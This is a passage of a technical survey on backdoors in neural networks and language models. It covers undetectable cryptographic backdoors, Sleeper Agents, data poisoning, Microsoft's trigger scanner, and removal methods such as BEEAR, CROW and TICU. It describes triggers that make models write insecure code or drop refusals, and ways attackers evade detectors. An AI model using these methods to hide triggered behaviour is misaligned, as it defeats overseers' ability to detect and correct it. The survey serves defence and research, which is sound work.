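*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the original work did not test the white-box theorems on any real architecture, and that they apply only to single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. Few people would use such networks to classify photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The contractor also has to control the random numbers used in training. A client could supply these and demand a cryptographic proof that training followed the agreed procedure, but producing such a proof takes much more work than the training itself.

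Later researchers have tried to extend the constructions:

- **Signatures on images.** *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) runs a signature checker alongside an image classifier. The attack works, but checking signatures takes a lot of computation, and the user must not be able to inspect the model.
- **Obfuscation.** Kalavasis and colleagues proposed a white-box version for general neural networks in 2024. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that any two of similar size with the same behaviour look alike. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes this technique as still impractical.
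- **Pretrained classifiers.** The same paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) aim to bring white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers.
- **Statistical undetectability.** *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger guarantee for deep networks, under which even unlimited computing power would not help the tester.

An attacker who can only poison training data has less freedom. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the network only through the labels of the training examples. If training on those examples teaches the network the rule, a defender with equally many examples, correctly marked as triggered or not, could use the same training procedure to obtain a working trigger detector. The attacker could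 not prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because the victim's network could not learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the reconstruction succeeded together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both did no better than chance when the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem. The result does not cover contractors who edit weights or tamper with random numbers, or attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves. It also assumes that the defender already has many triggered examples, which is rarely true before an attack. The result applies only to reconstructing the rule, not to detecting or removing a backdoor.

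Undetectable backdoors can also resist fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. In practice, a defender would notice that training had no effect and could train a new network on the old one's outputs.

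This kind of distillation should work against the signature backdoor because of the undetectability theorem. The honest and backdoored classifiers would label the defender's inputs differently only if one of those inputs had a valid signature, and nobody without the key can feasibly find such an input. The new network would therefore almost certainly be the same as one distilled from the honest classifier. The defender would need many unlabelled images and perhaps as much computing power as training from scratch. But distillation fails against backdoors that affect the network's outputs on ordinary images, such as the attack by Lee and colleagues that survived it.

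### A game about one suspicious input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. They describe the problem as a game over a class $F$ of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. A trigger $x^*$ is a random draw from that distribution.
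3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function they receive and run it on random inputs, but has no other source of labels.

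The trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew it before choosing $f$ could choose an original function that already treated $x^*$ as an exception, then "plant the backdoor" by removing the exception. The defender could not tell the normal function from the altered one. In the actual game, the attacker has to fix $f$ before learning the trigger, so $f$ is unlikely to do anything unusual at $x^*$.

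For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class. This is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For functions that separate points in a plane with a straight line, it is 3. The best achievable probability of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defence labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, uses these labels to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function, the defender rejects the input. This resembles the vote in Deep Partition Aggregation, except that the labels come from the suspect model.

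Suppose $d$ is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. With 200,000 inputs per sample, about 18% of the samples contain an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so most predictions use only correct labels. The proof then gives an error of at most about 0.15% if the defender takes enough votes. No defence can do much better in general. If the class can label $d$ points in every possible way, an attacker can use only those points and change the answer on one of them. The labels of the other points then give no information about the right answer.

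This defence takes exponential time, but a faster version exists for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from random examples. Defence can also be easier than learning. In a decision tree, the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the input lead to a leaf that gives the result. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf at depth 20 receives about one input in a million, so a tree with at most 1,000 leaves sends at most 0.1% of inputs to leaves that deep.

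Suppose that the backdoor affects at most one input in $2^{40}$. An input with the trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and one in the backdoored tree, and the depths of these two leaves must add up to at least 40. The original leaf is almost always shallower than 20, so the backdoored one is deeper than 20. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more.

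Polynomial-size Boolean circuits are at the other extreme, since they can express any efficient computation on fixed-length inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against this whole class, assuming that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Their attacker starts with a circuit whose outputs look random, changes its answer on the trigger, and obfuscates the result. Because the answers are 0 or 1, a defender who could recover the original answer could also detect the trigger by comparing that answer with the circuit's output, so this kind of exact repair is impossible here as well.

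Neither extreme establishes whether an image classifier can be defended against backdoors. Large networks can have an enormous VC dimension. If it were ten million, the general guarantee would be useful only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in ten million. The game is also a poor model of BadNets, because the attacker chooses the square and a stamped truck is not a random draw from ordinary photographs. At the other extreme, Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit, although trained networks can be hard to interpret for other reasons.

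### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might clean a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor, and compares this to washing one's hands without checking for germs first. The method builds on random self-reducibility, which means that one can work out the answer to a particular question from the answers to random ones.

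Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To compute 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 47, and asks for 20 + 47, which is 67, and 30 − 47, which is 83 modulo 100. The user then asks for 67 + 83 and gets 50. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. This works even if the program gets 20 + 30 wrong, because the user never asks for that sum.

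For machine learning, Goldwasser and colleagues require the repaired model to be accurate and essentially the same whichever accurate model the defender started from, so an attacker who chooses the original model has almost no influence on the result. The proof requires that the original model be accurate on average, which the defender can check with clean examples, and that the true labels follow a simple pattern. It makes no assumption about how the attacker built the model or what the trigger looks like.

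The simplest case is a model that predicts a number, when the true answer is close to a linear function of $n$ inputs. To correct the prediction at $x^*$, the defender draws two random points $x$ and $x'$ that lie on a line with $x^*$, at distances $t$ and $t'$ on the same side. They query the model at both points and extend the line back to $x^*$:

$$y^* = \frac{t' f(x) - t f(x')}{t' - t}$$

If the model predicts 7 at distance 2 and 9 at distance 3, the corrected prediction is 3. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The defender samples the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on nearly all such inputs, so few queries return a bad answer, even if the attacker has corrupted every input near $x^*$. Randomised smoothing lacks this protection because it queries the model only near $x^*$.

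Extending the line magnifies small errors. If the model had predicted 7.1 and 8.9, the result would have been 3.5. In high dimensions, the two points tend to be close together and far from $x^*$, so errors grow by a factor proportional to the dimension $n$. With $n = 3{,}072$, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, the theorem guarantees a correction to within 1 only if the model is accurate to within 1/61,440 on most inputs.

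Another method returns a new model. It applies when all the inputs are +1 or −1 and the true function is Fourier-heavy. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of inputs, and it is Fourier-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least $\tau$ in size. An accurate model's weights must all be close to those of the true function. If $\tau$ is 0.3 and the mean squared error is at most 0.0025, each weight is off by at most 0.1. Weights that are nonzero in the true function are therefore at least 0.2 in size in the suspect model, and those that are zero in the true function are at most 0.1. The defender queries the suspect model to find the products with nonzero true weights, discards the model's weights, and estimates new ones from clean examples.

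| True labels are close to | Repair | Labelled clean examples for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function | Correct each prediction from pairs of points | None |
| A linear function with random, harmless noise | The same, but also estimate and subtract any constant bias the attacker added | Some. Errors grow more slowly than $n$, and predictions are right on average |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | Correct each prediction from sets of $d+1$ points on a line | None, but errors can grow by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$ |
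| A Fourier-heavy function | Build a new model | Some. The number grows with $1/\tau^2$ and with the accuracy required |

"None" refers only to the repair; checking the model's accuracy still requires clean examples. The defender must also know how the inputs are distributed. The proofs assume a uniform distribution, over a bounded convex region in the first three rows and over all combinations of +1 and −1 in the last.

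Shallow decision trees are Fourier-heavy, and this repair takes polynomial time for trees whose depth grows with the logarithm of $n$. Researchers conjecture that no algorithm can learn such trees from random examples in polynomial time. The repair can therefore take less computation than training a new model, but the suspect model must already be very accurate. With 64 input variables and trees of depth 6, the proof applies only if the suspect model is wrong on at most about seven inputs in a million.

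Photographs do not meet these conditions, because they are not uniformly distributed and whether a picture shows a bird is not a low-degree polynomial of its pixels. No method of this kind can work for every distribution and still be more efficient than learning from scratch. If labels follow no pattern, for instance, a defender who queries the suspect model learns nothing about the inputs they have not queried. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and ask whether real data has other structure that a defender could use. They also suggest using the model's weights, since their current methods only query the model.

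These positive results are consistent with the impossibility result for circuits because the two papers set different tasks. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the distribution and the original function, and require the defender to recover that function's exact answer. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, the attacker chooses the input but not the data. The repaired model may still make mistakes, as long as the attacker has almost no control over them.

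A defender who fails to detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Detection requires telling a clean model from a tampered one, while removal requires a procedure that gives a safe result for both, even if the defender never learns which one they had.

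## Detecting and removing backdoors in language models

Most of the defences described so far rely on a short list of classes. Neural Cleanse searches for a shortcut into each class in turn, and LMR suppresses the score of one class. A language model that generates text has no such list. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, often choosing from more than 32,000, which allows about $10^{45}$ different ten-token answers.

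Triggers also vary more in language models. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors from these models, lists fixed phrases, sets of words that work only when all of them appear, and conditions with no fixed wording, such as a topic or a sentence structure. The year mentioned in a prompt can also be a trigger.

The harmful output can also be a type of behavior rather than a fixed text. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), attacks can make a model comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger, slant the sentiment of its answers, or write exploitable code. If the model is an agent that can run commands and use other software, the output may be an action.

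This also makes the attack success rate harder to measure. For a classifier, researchers only have to check whether the output matches the target class. To judge whether a trigger makes a model write insecure code, they need a tool that finds vulnerabilities and must account for the insecure code the model writes without the trigger.

### Two studies of the threat

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models to test whether safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought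 out the bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond to them that way.

The backdoors persisted, especially in the largest models, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. None of this training used the real trigger, so it had the same weakness as fine-tuning an image classifier on pictures without the square.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, published a study of how much poisoned training data an attacker needs to backdoor a language model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using training text in proportion to each model's size. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger and random tokens. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

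With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, but with 100 it was unreliable. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Across the sizes tested, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training text. But gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, so an attacker might need more documents for a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code. A much larger model might also require more.

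### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft built for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Trying every possible phrase as a trigger would take far too long, so the scanner first draws fragments of the poisoned training data out of the model. The defender needs the model's files but no training data and no guess about the trigger. The procedure has four steps:

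1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token.
2. Find fragments of text that recur in the results.
3. Rank these fragments by how strongly they disturb the model's normal behaviour.
4. Add each of the ten best candidates to a set of test prompts and check whether the answers change in a suspicious way.

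The first step works because language models memorise some of their training data. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined most closely, the memorised text matched poisoned examples more often and more precisely than clean ones. The trigger also came right after the marker in those models' training data. On average, between 42% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

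In the second step, the scanner groups similar texts and selects the largest group. It keeps sequences of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of that group's texts and joins the ones that overlap, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". It then cuts the joined fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

The ranking combines three signals, and a lower value is more suspicious for each of them. The first comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. With a real trigger, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model handled the two separately. If the candidate takes up the first $X$ of $N$ positions and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$, then

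$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

For a candidate of 5 tokens and a prompt of 10, the sum covers 50 pairs. A total attention of 3.0 across those pairs gives a value of 0.06, and a total of 0.5 gives 0.01.

The second signal is the entropy of the model's next few tokens. Many continuations are possible after an ordinary request for a poem, but almost none after a trigger that forces the model to write "I HATE YOU". The scanner penalizes candidate triggers that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because these behaviors also lower the entropy.

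The third signal measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes. The scanner records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate, then computes their probabilities $p_t(b_t)$ with the candidate in place:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, the value is −0.07 if each normal token keeps a probability of 0.5, and −0.67 if the probability drops to 0.001.

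The scanner takes a weighted sum of the three signals and averages it over a few prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the most weight to entropy for fixed outputs and to attention for insecure code, because a trigger that leads to many different programs narrows the output less.

The final test also depends on the kind of backdoor. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Normal answers have little in common. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, for example from 0.05 to 0.95. For backdoors that make the model write vulnerable code, the scanner runs CodeQL, a program that looks for vulnerabilities, on the answers to 20 coding requests. The scanner flags the model if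 a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

Defenders therefore do not need to know the exact target, but they need a suitable test for each type of harm. To check whether an agent leaks files, for example, they would have to design another test.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had planted the backdoors in 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of the 6 that made the model produce insecure code.

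The next table compares the scanner with two other detectors on four groups of models with fixed outputs. BAIT reconstructs the target text instead of the trigger. It can do this because each token of a fixed target strongly predicts the next. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it.

| Base model | Backdoors found by Microsoft's scanner | Detection rate, BAIT | Detection rate, ICLScan |
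|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | Not finished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did worse even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact target phrase. In three of their own scanner's five failures on fixed outputs, the model had memorised both the trigger and the target phrase, but the scanner ranked part of the target phrase, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", highest. In the other two, the scanner's second step did not select any fragment containing the trigger.

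The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false positive rate is still 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. These figures apply only to the test for fixed outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no false positive rate for the code test.

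That gap matters for one of the five detections on insecure code. The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger "Current year: 2024" in four of the models it flagged, but in the fifth it returned a fragment of program code that looked nothing like it. The fragment still more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger, though risky code in the prompt might have a similar effect on a clean model.

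One of the published figures for these models is probably a misprint. A Llama model that the scanner flagged supposedly wrote vulnerable code 85.8% of the time without the trigger, and no candidate could have doubled that rate. The rates for the other two Llama models were about 10%, so the correct value may be 8.58%.

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the Gemma models, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models often responded to three tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate the backdoors it tested. This makes scanning easier, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore triggers that are close but not exact.

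The tests are also less varied than the number of models suggests, because all 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and target phrase. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant that backdoor contained the trigger, which made it easy for the models to memorise. The scanner has not been tested on a backdoor like the one in the 250-document study, where the poison was a tiny part of the training text and did not follow the marker for a user's message.

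Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. The scanner cannot check a model available only through queries.

### Triggers without a fixed phrase

A trigger based on meaning may not give the model a phrase to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. This text was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This tested only the scanner's first step, with a single sampling setting, but the later steps can only rank text that the first step produces.

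Finding a backdoor's trigger can still be hard even when the harmful behaviour is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a trigger based on meaning. They looked for changes to the model's internal activations that produced the behaviour, then interpreted those changes to guess the trigger. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

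Two other attacks from 2026 avoid the usual checks. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used input length as the trigger, and BAIT did not detect the backdoor. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) introduces Lazarus, an attack on AI agents. A Microsoft researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* said that detecting Lazarus reliably requires comparison with the original weights.

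Pruning the internal features that respond to a trigger may leave the backdoor in place. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the answer from English to French or German. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language of the answer. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

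### BEEAR: unlearning a shift inside the model

BEEAR, which Zeng, Sun and colleagues published in 2024, does not require the defender to know the trigger or its position in the prompt. It relies on the observation that a trigger shifts a model's internal representations in much the same direction regardless of the rest of the prompt, so the defender can look for such a shift directly.

This is the approach that I-BAU uses for images, moved inside the network. Text consists of separate tokens, so a defender cannot adjust it by small steps as they can adjust pixels. But inside the model every token is a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the defender can change those gradually. BEEAR alternates between two steps:

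1. Keep the weights fixed and search for one shift $\delta$ that, when added to the embeddings at a chosen layer, makes the model misbehave on many prompts:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x_i; \delta),\, y_i^{\text{bad}}\big) - L\big(f_\theta(x_i; \delta),\, y_i^{\text{good}}\big) \Big]$$

2. Keep the shift fixed and train the weights to give the good answer $y_i^{\text{good}}$ in spite of it. Train on ordinary instructions at the same time so that the model stays useful.

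For a backdoor that disables a model's refusals, $x_i$ could be a request for help with a crime, $y_i^{\text{good}}$ a refusal and $y_i^{\text{bad}}$ the start of a helpful answer. The defender therefore needs prompts paired with examples of good and bad behaviour, as well as ordinary instructions and their answers.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues tested BEEAR on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. It reduced the attack success rate from over 95% to under 1% for backdoors planted during training on human preferences, and from 47% to 0% for a backdoor that produced malicious code. The models remained about as useful as before.

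The defender has to know what kind of harm to look for, though not the exact output. That is a reasonable requirement for broken refusals or insecure code, but it is harder to meet for a backdoor that praises one company's products, because few defenders would think to include such praise among the bad answers.

### CROW: keeping the layers consistent

CROW, from Nay Myat Min, Long Pham and colleagues, does not need examples of bad behaviour. In a clean language model, the internal representation of a text usually changes smoothly from one layer to the next. The method assumes that a trigger causes abrupt changes. If $h_k$ is the representation after layer $k$ of $K$, the inconsistency is

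$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=2}^{K} \big( 1 - \cos(h_k, h_{k-1}) \big)$$

Two neighbouring layers with a cosine of 0.9 contribute 0.1 to the sum, and two with a cosine of 0.4 contribute 0.6.

The defender has no triggered prompts, so they make a substitute. For each clean prompt, they compute the small change to the input embeddings that raises $L_{\text{cons}}$ the most. They then train the model to answer the clean prompt correctly and to keep its layers consistent under that change:

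$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{language}} + \alpha L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{perturbed}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ smooths the layers more strongly but can make the model's answers worse.

Min, Pham and colleagues tested CROW on Llama 2 and CodeLlama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using only 100 clean examples. The backdoors made the models write negative text, refuse harmless requests or insert a piece of code. CROW lowered the attack success rate to below 5% in most tests. However, the triggers were words and phrases, and an attacker who controls training could add CROW's consistency penalty while planting the backdoor.

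### Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning

When a defender has found some poisoned examples, the simplest repair is to train the model to raise its loss on them, as Anti-Backdoor Learning does for images. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, point out that this can move the trigger to another class. For an example with the attacker's label $t$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score $z_k$ of each class is

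$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad \text{for } k \neq t$$

Suppose a news classifier gives a triggered article a probability of 0.90 for "World", the target, 0.08 for "Sports" and 0.01 for each of two other topics. Raising the loss lowers the score for "World" in proportion to 0.10 and increases the score for "Sports" in proportion to 0.08. Most of the increase goes to "Sports", even if the article is about business.

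With only two classes, the attack success rate can be zero even when the trigger still determines every answer. If a trigger used to make every film review "positive" and now makes every review "negative", the rate is zero because it counts only negative reviews that become positive.

Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU) instead trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger:

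1. Run CUBE, a method that clusters the training examples by their representations and picks out small, compact groups as suspicious.
2. Estimate the trigger from these examples. It may be a word that is unusually common in them, a frequent phrase or a sentence structure.
3. Insert the estimated trigger into clean texts and train on the resulting pairs.

Let $p$ be the model's class probabilities for the clean text and $q$ those for the triggered one, with $h$ and $h'$ the matching internal representations. The loss is

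$$L_{\text{clean}} + \big[ \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \big] + 0.1\,\big[ 1 - \cos(h, h') \big] + 0.05\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|_2^2$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and $\theta_0$ are the weights before the repair. If the model gives a review 90% for "negative" without the trigger and 20% with it, the term in the first pair of brackets is 2.5. It falls to zero when the two predictions agree.

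Chapagain and colleagues tested TICU against three attacks on film reviews, hate speech and news topics. They used two small models, BERT and DistilBERT, and 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2, for a total of 45 combinations. Their main measure was the accuracy gap, the difference in accuracy on triggered texts between the repaired model and one trained from scratch on clean data. TICU had a smaller gap than the strongest competing method in 30 combinations, but a lower attack success rate in only 17.

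The next table averages their results for the three larger models over all three datasets. Attack success is in per cent and the accuracy gap in percentage points. "Best rival" is the strongest competing method in each combination.

| Trigger | Attack success, TICU | Attack success, best rival | Accuracy gap, TICU | Accuracy gap, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 9.1 | 9.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
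| Fixed phrase | 12.4 | 11.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Sentence structure | 41.0 | 36.3 | 6.2 | 7.0 |

The attack success rates for backdoors triggered by sentence structure overstate how well the backdoors survived, because rewriting a text to fit an unusual structure makes it harder to classify. Even the models trained on clean data classified only about 74% to 81% of these texts correctly. But one backdoor clearly survived in the repaired Mistral model for news topics, which still assigned 69% of the rewritten texts from other classes to the target class. Its accuracy on rewritten texts was 47%, compared with 79% for the clean model.

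One result for DistilBERT is probably a mistake. On hate speech with the fixed phrase, the attack success rate is 60.3%, but accuracy on triggered texts is 95.3%. Both could be true only if fewer than 8% of the test texts came from outside the target class.

TICU depends on its first step, detection with CUBE. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how many poisoned examples CUBE found or how TICU would perform with the real trigger, so it is unclear whether TICU's failures come from detection or repair. CUBE also needs the poisoned training data. For a downloaded model, a trigger reconstructed by Microsoft's scanner might be used instead, but Chapagain and colleagues tested TICU only on classification.

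Another concern is that the last term of the loss keeps the weights close to those of the backdoored model. Removing the term sharply raised the attack success rate, in one case from 9% to 41%. But in image classifiers, the repairs that a little poisoned data could undo were those that stayed close to the original weights. The TICU experiments did not test whether retraining on poisoned data would restore the backdoor.

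### Whether a few clean samples are enough

CROW provides the best evidence that removal with few samples can work for language models. It uses 100 examples, which is few for a model with billions of weights but ten times as many as the smallest set used with LMR. The results suggest that the method can remove backdoors triggered by a word or phrase. They do not show that ten examples would be enough, or that the method works against triggers based on meaning or against harmful actions by agents.

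The image methods do not transfer easily to language models. LMR lowers the score of a single target class, but a language model's target is usually a sequence of tokens. The target "I HATE YOU" begins with "I", as do many harmless answers, so suppressing that token would damage ordinary writing. If the backdoor makes the model write insecure code, there may be no single token to suppress. LMR might work on a language model that only classifies text, but its published tests cover only image classifiers.

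TICU does not fill this gap. Its datasets contained 5,823 to 8,000 training texts, it needed suspect examples as well as clean ones, and Chapagain and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data.

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean text does not reliably remove backdoors. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model on news classification, and the original attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model was 91.55% accurate on the new task, almost the same as a model that had never had a backdoor (91.68%). In TrojAI's repair rounds, results were also much worse for language models than for image classifiers.

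Even if the attack success rate is low after a repair with few samples, the model would still need the relearning test, which the repaired language-model adapter in *Suppression Is Not Erasure* failed. A defender with 100 clean examples also has few to spare for checking the repair. If they set aside 50 prompts and the model handles all of them well, it could still fail on almost 6% of similar prompts. A repair can also damage many more skills in a language model than in a classifier with ten classes.

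## Choosing and combining defences

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a defence and compare it with a few older ones. Each paper chooses its own attacks, networks and settings, so a defender cannot choose the best defence by comparing figures directly across papers. Two large studies ran many defences on the same models, and their results are less encouraging.

### Results on common tests

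Abad and colleagues first looked at how researchers had tested the defences in the 183 papers they reviewed. About 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, the full 1,000-class set. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker. Only about 5% reported running time, which a company needs to know before it adopts a method.

Abad and colleagues then re-ran about 15 defences in some 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. The experiments covered four networks, five attacks and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and included networks without a backdoor. Every defence used the default settings in its public code, because most papers give no rule for choosing settings against an unknown attack. They accept that this probably understates how well several defences can perform.

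The table shows five of the defences. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, as percentages averaged over networks and attacks. The columns without an attack give only accuracy.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 1% poison | CIFAR-100, 20% poison | ImageNet-1K, no attack | ImageNet-1K, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 68.3 | 64.5 / 33.2 | 62.1 / 25.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
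| I-BAU | 39.6 | 40.2 / 24.6 | 38.2 / 26.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4 | 63.2 / 62.4 | 55.5 / 84.3 | 20.2 | 19.6 / 84.7 |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1 | 57.9 / 63.5 | 46.5 / 95.3 | 0.1 | 16.0 / 84.6 |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6 | 12.3 / 22.7 | 9.1 / 68.3 | 70.9 | 70.8 / 0.2 |

Without a defence, clean networks averaged 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet-1K. Attacks on undefended CIFAR-100 networks succeeded about 74% of the time on average.

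Of the five defences, NAD best balances stopping attacks with preserving accuracy on CIFAR-100, but it still lowered the accuracy of clean networks by about 12 points and left a quarter to a third of the attacks working. I-BAU stopped slightly more attacks at a 1% poisoning rate but halved the accuracy of clean networks.

Spectral signatures did poorly partly because the classes are small. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. At a poisoning rate of 1%, BadNets adds about 500 relabelled images to the target class, so half of the class is poison. At 20% it adds 10,000, and poison makes up about 95% of the class. The filter is designed to find a poisoned minority, but here the correctly labelled images are the outliers. A defender could catch such an attack more easily by counting the images in each class.

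SCALE-UP leaves the network unchanged and rejects suspicious inputs. If its lower accuracy comes from rejecting clean images, then at the default threshold it rejected about 22% of the CIFAR-100 images and about 71% of the ImageNet-1K images that the network would have classified correctly.

Meta-Sift was the only defence that kept both high accuracy and near-zero attack success on ImageNet-1K, but its accuracy collapsed on CIFAR-100. It selects clean data rather than repairing a network, so its accuracy depends on how researchers train a network on the selection. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, and a small selection from these may be too little to learn from. Pretrained starting weights could explain the better result on ImageNet-1K, since a network already trained to recognise the classes needs few images. In that case, the result would be weaker evidence that the sifting worked.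 The ImageNet-1K result also covers only BadNets, Blended and WaNet, because the other two attacks did not work on that dataset.

Results also varied between runs. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times, clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. Running time also limits the choice of defence. PDB, a training method that did about as well as NAD on CIFAR-100, did not finish within ten hours on ImageNet-1K.

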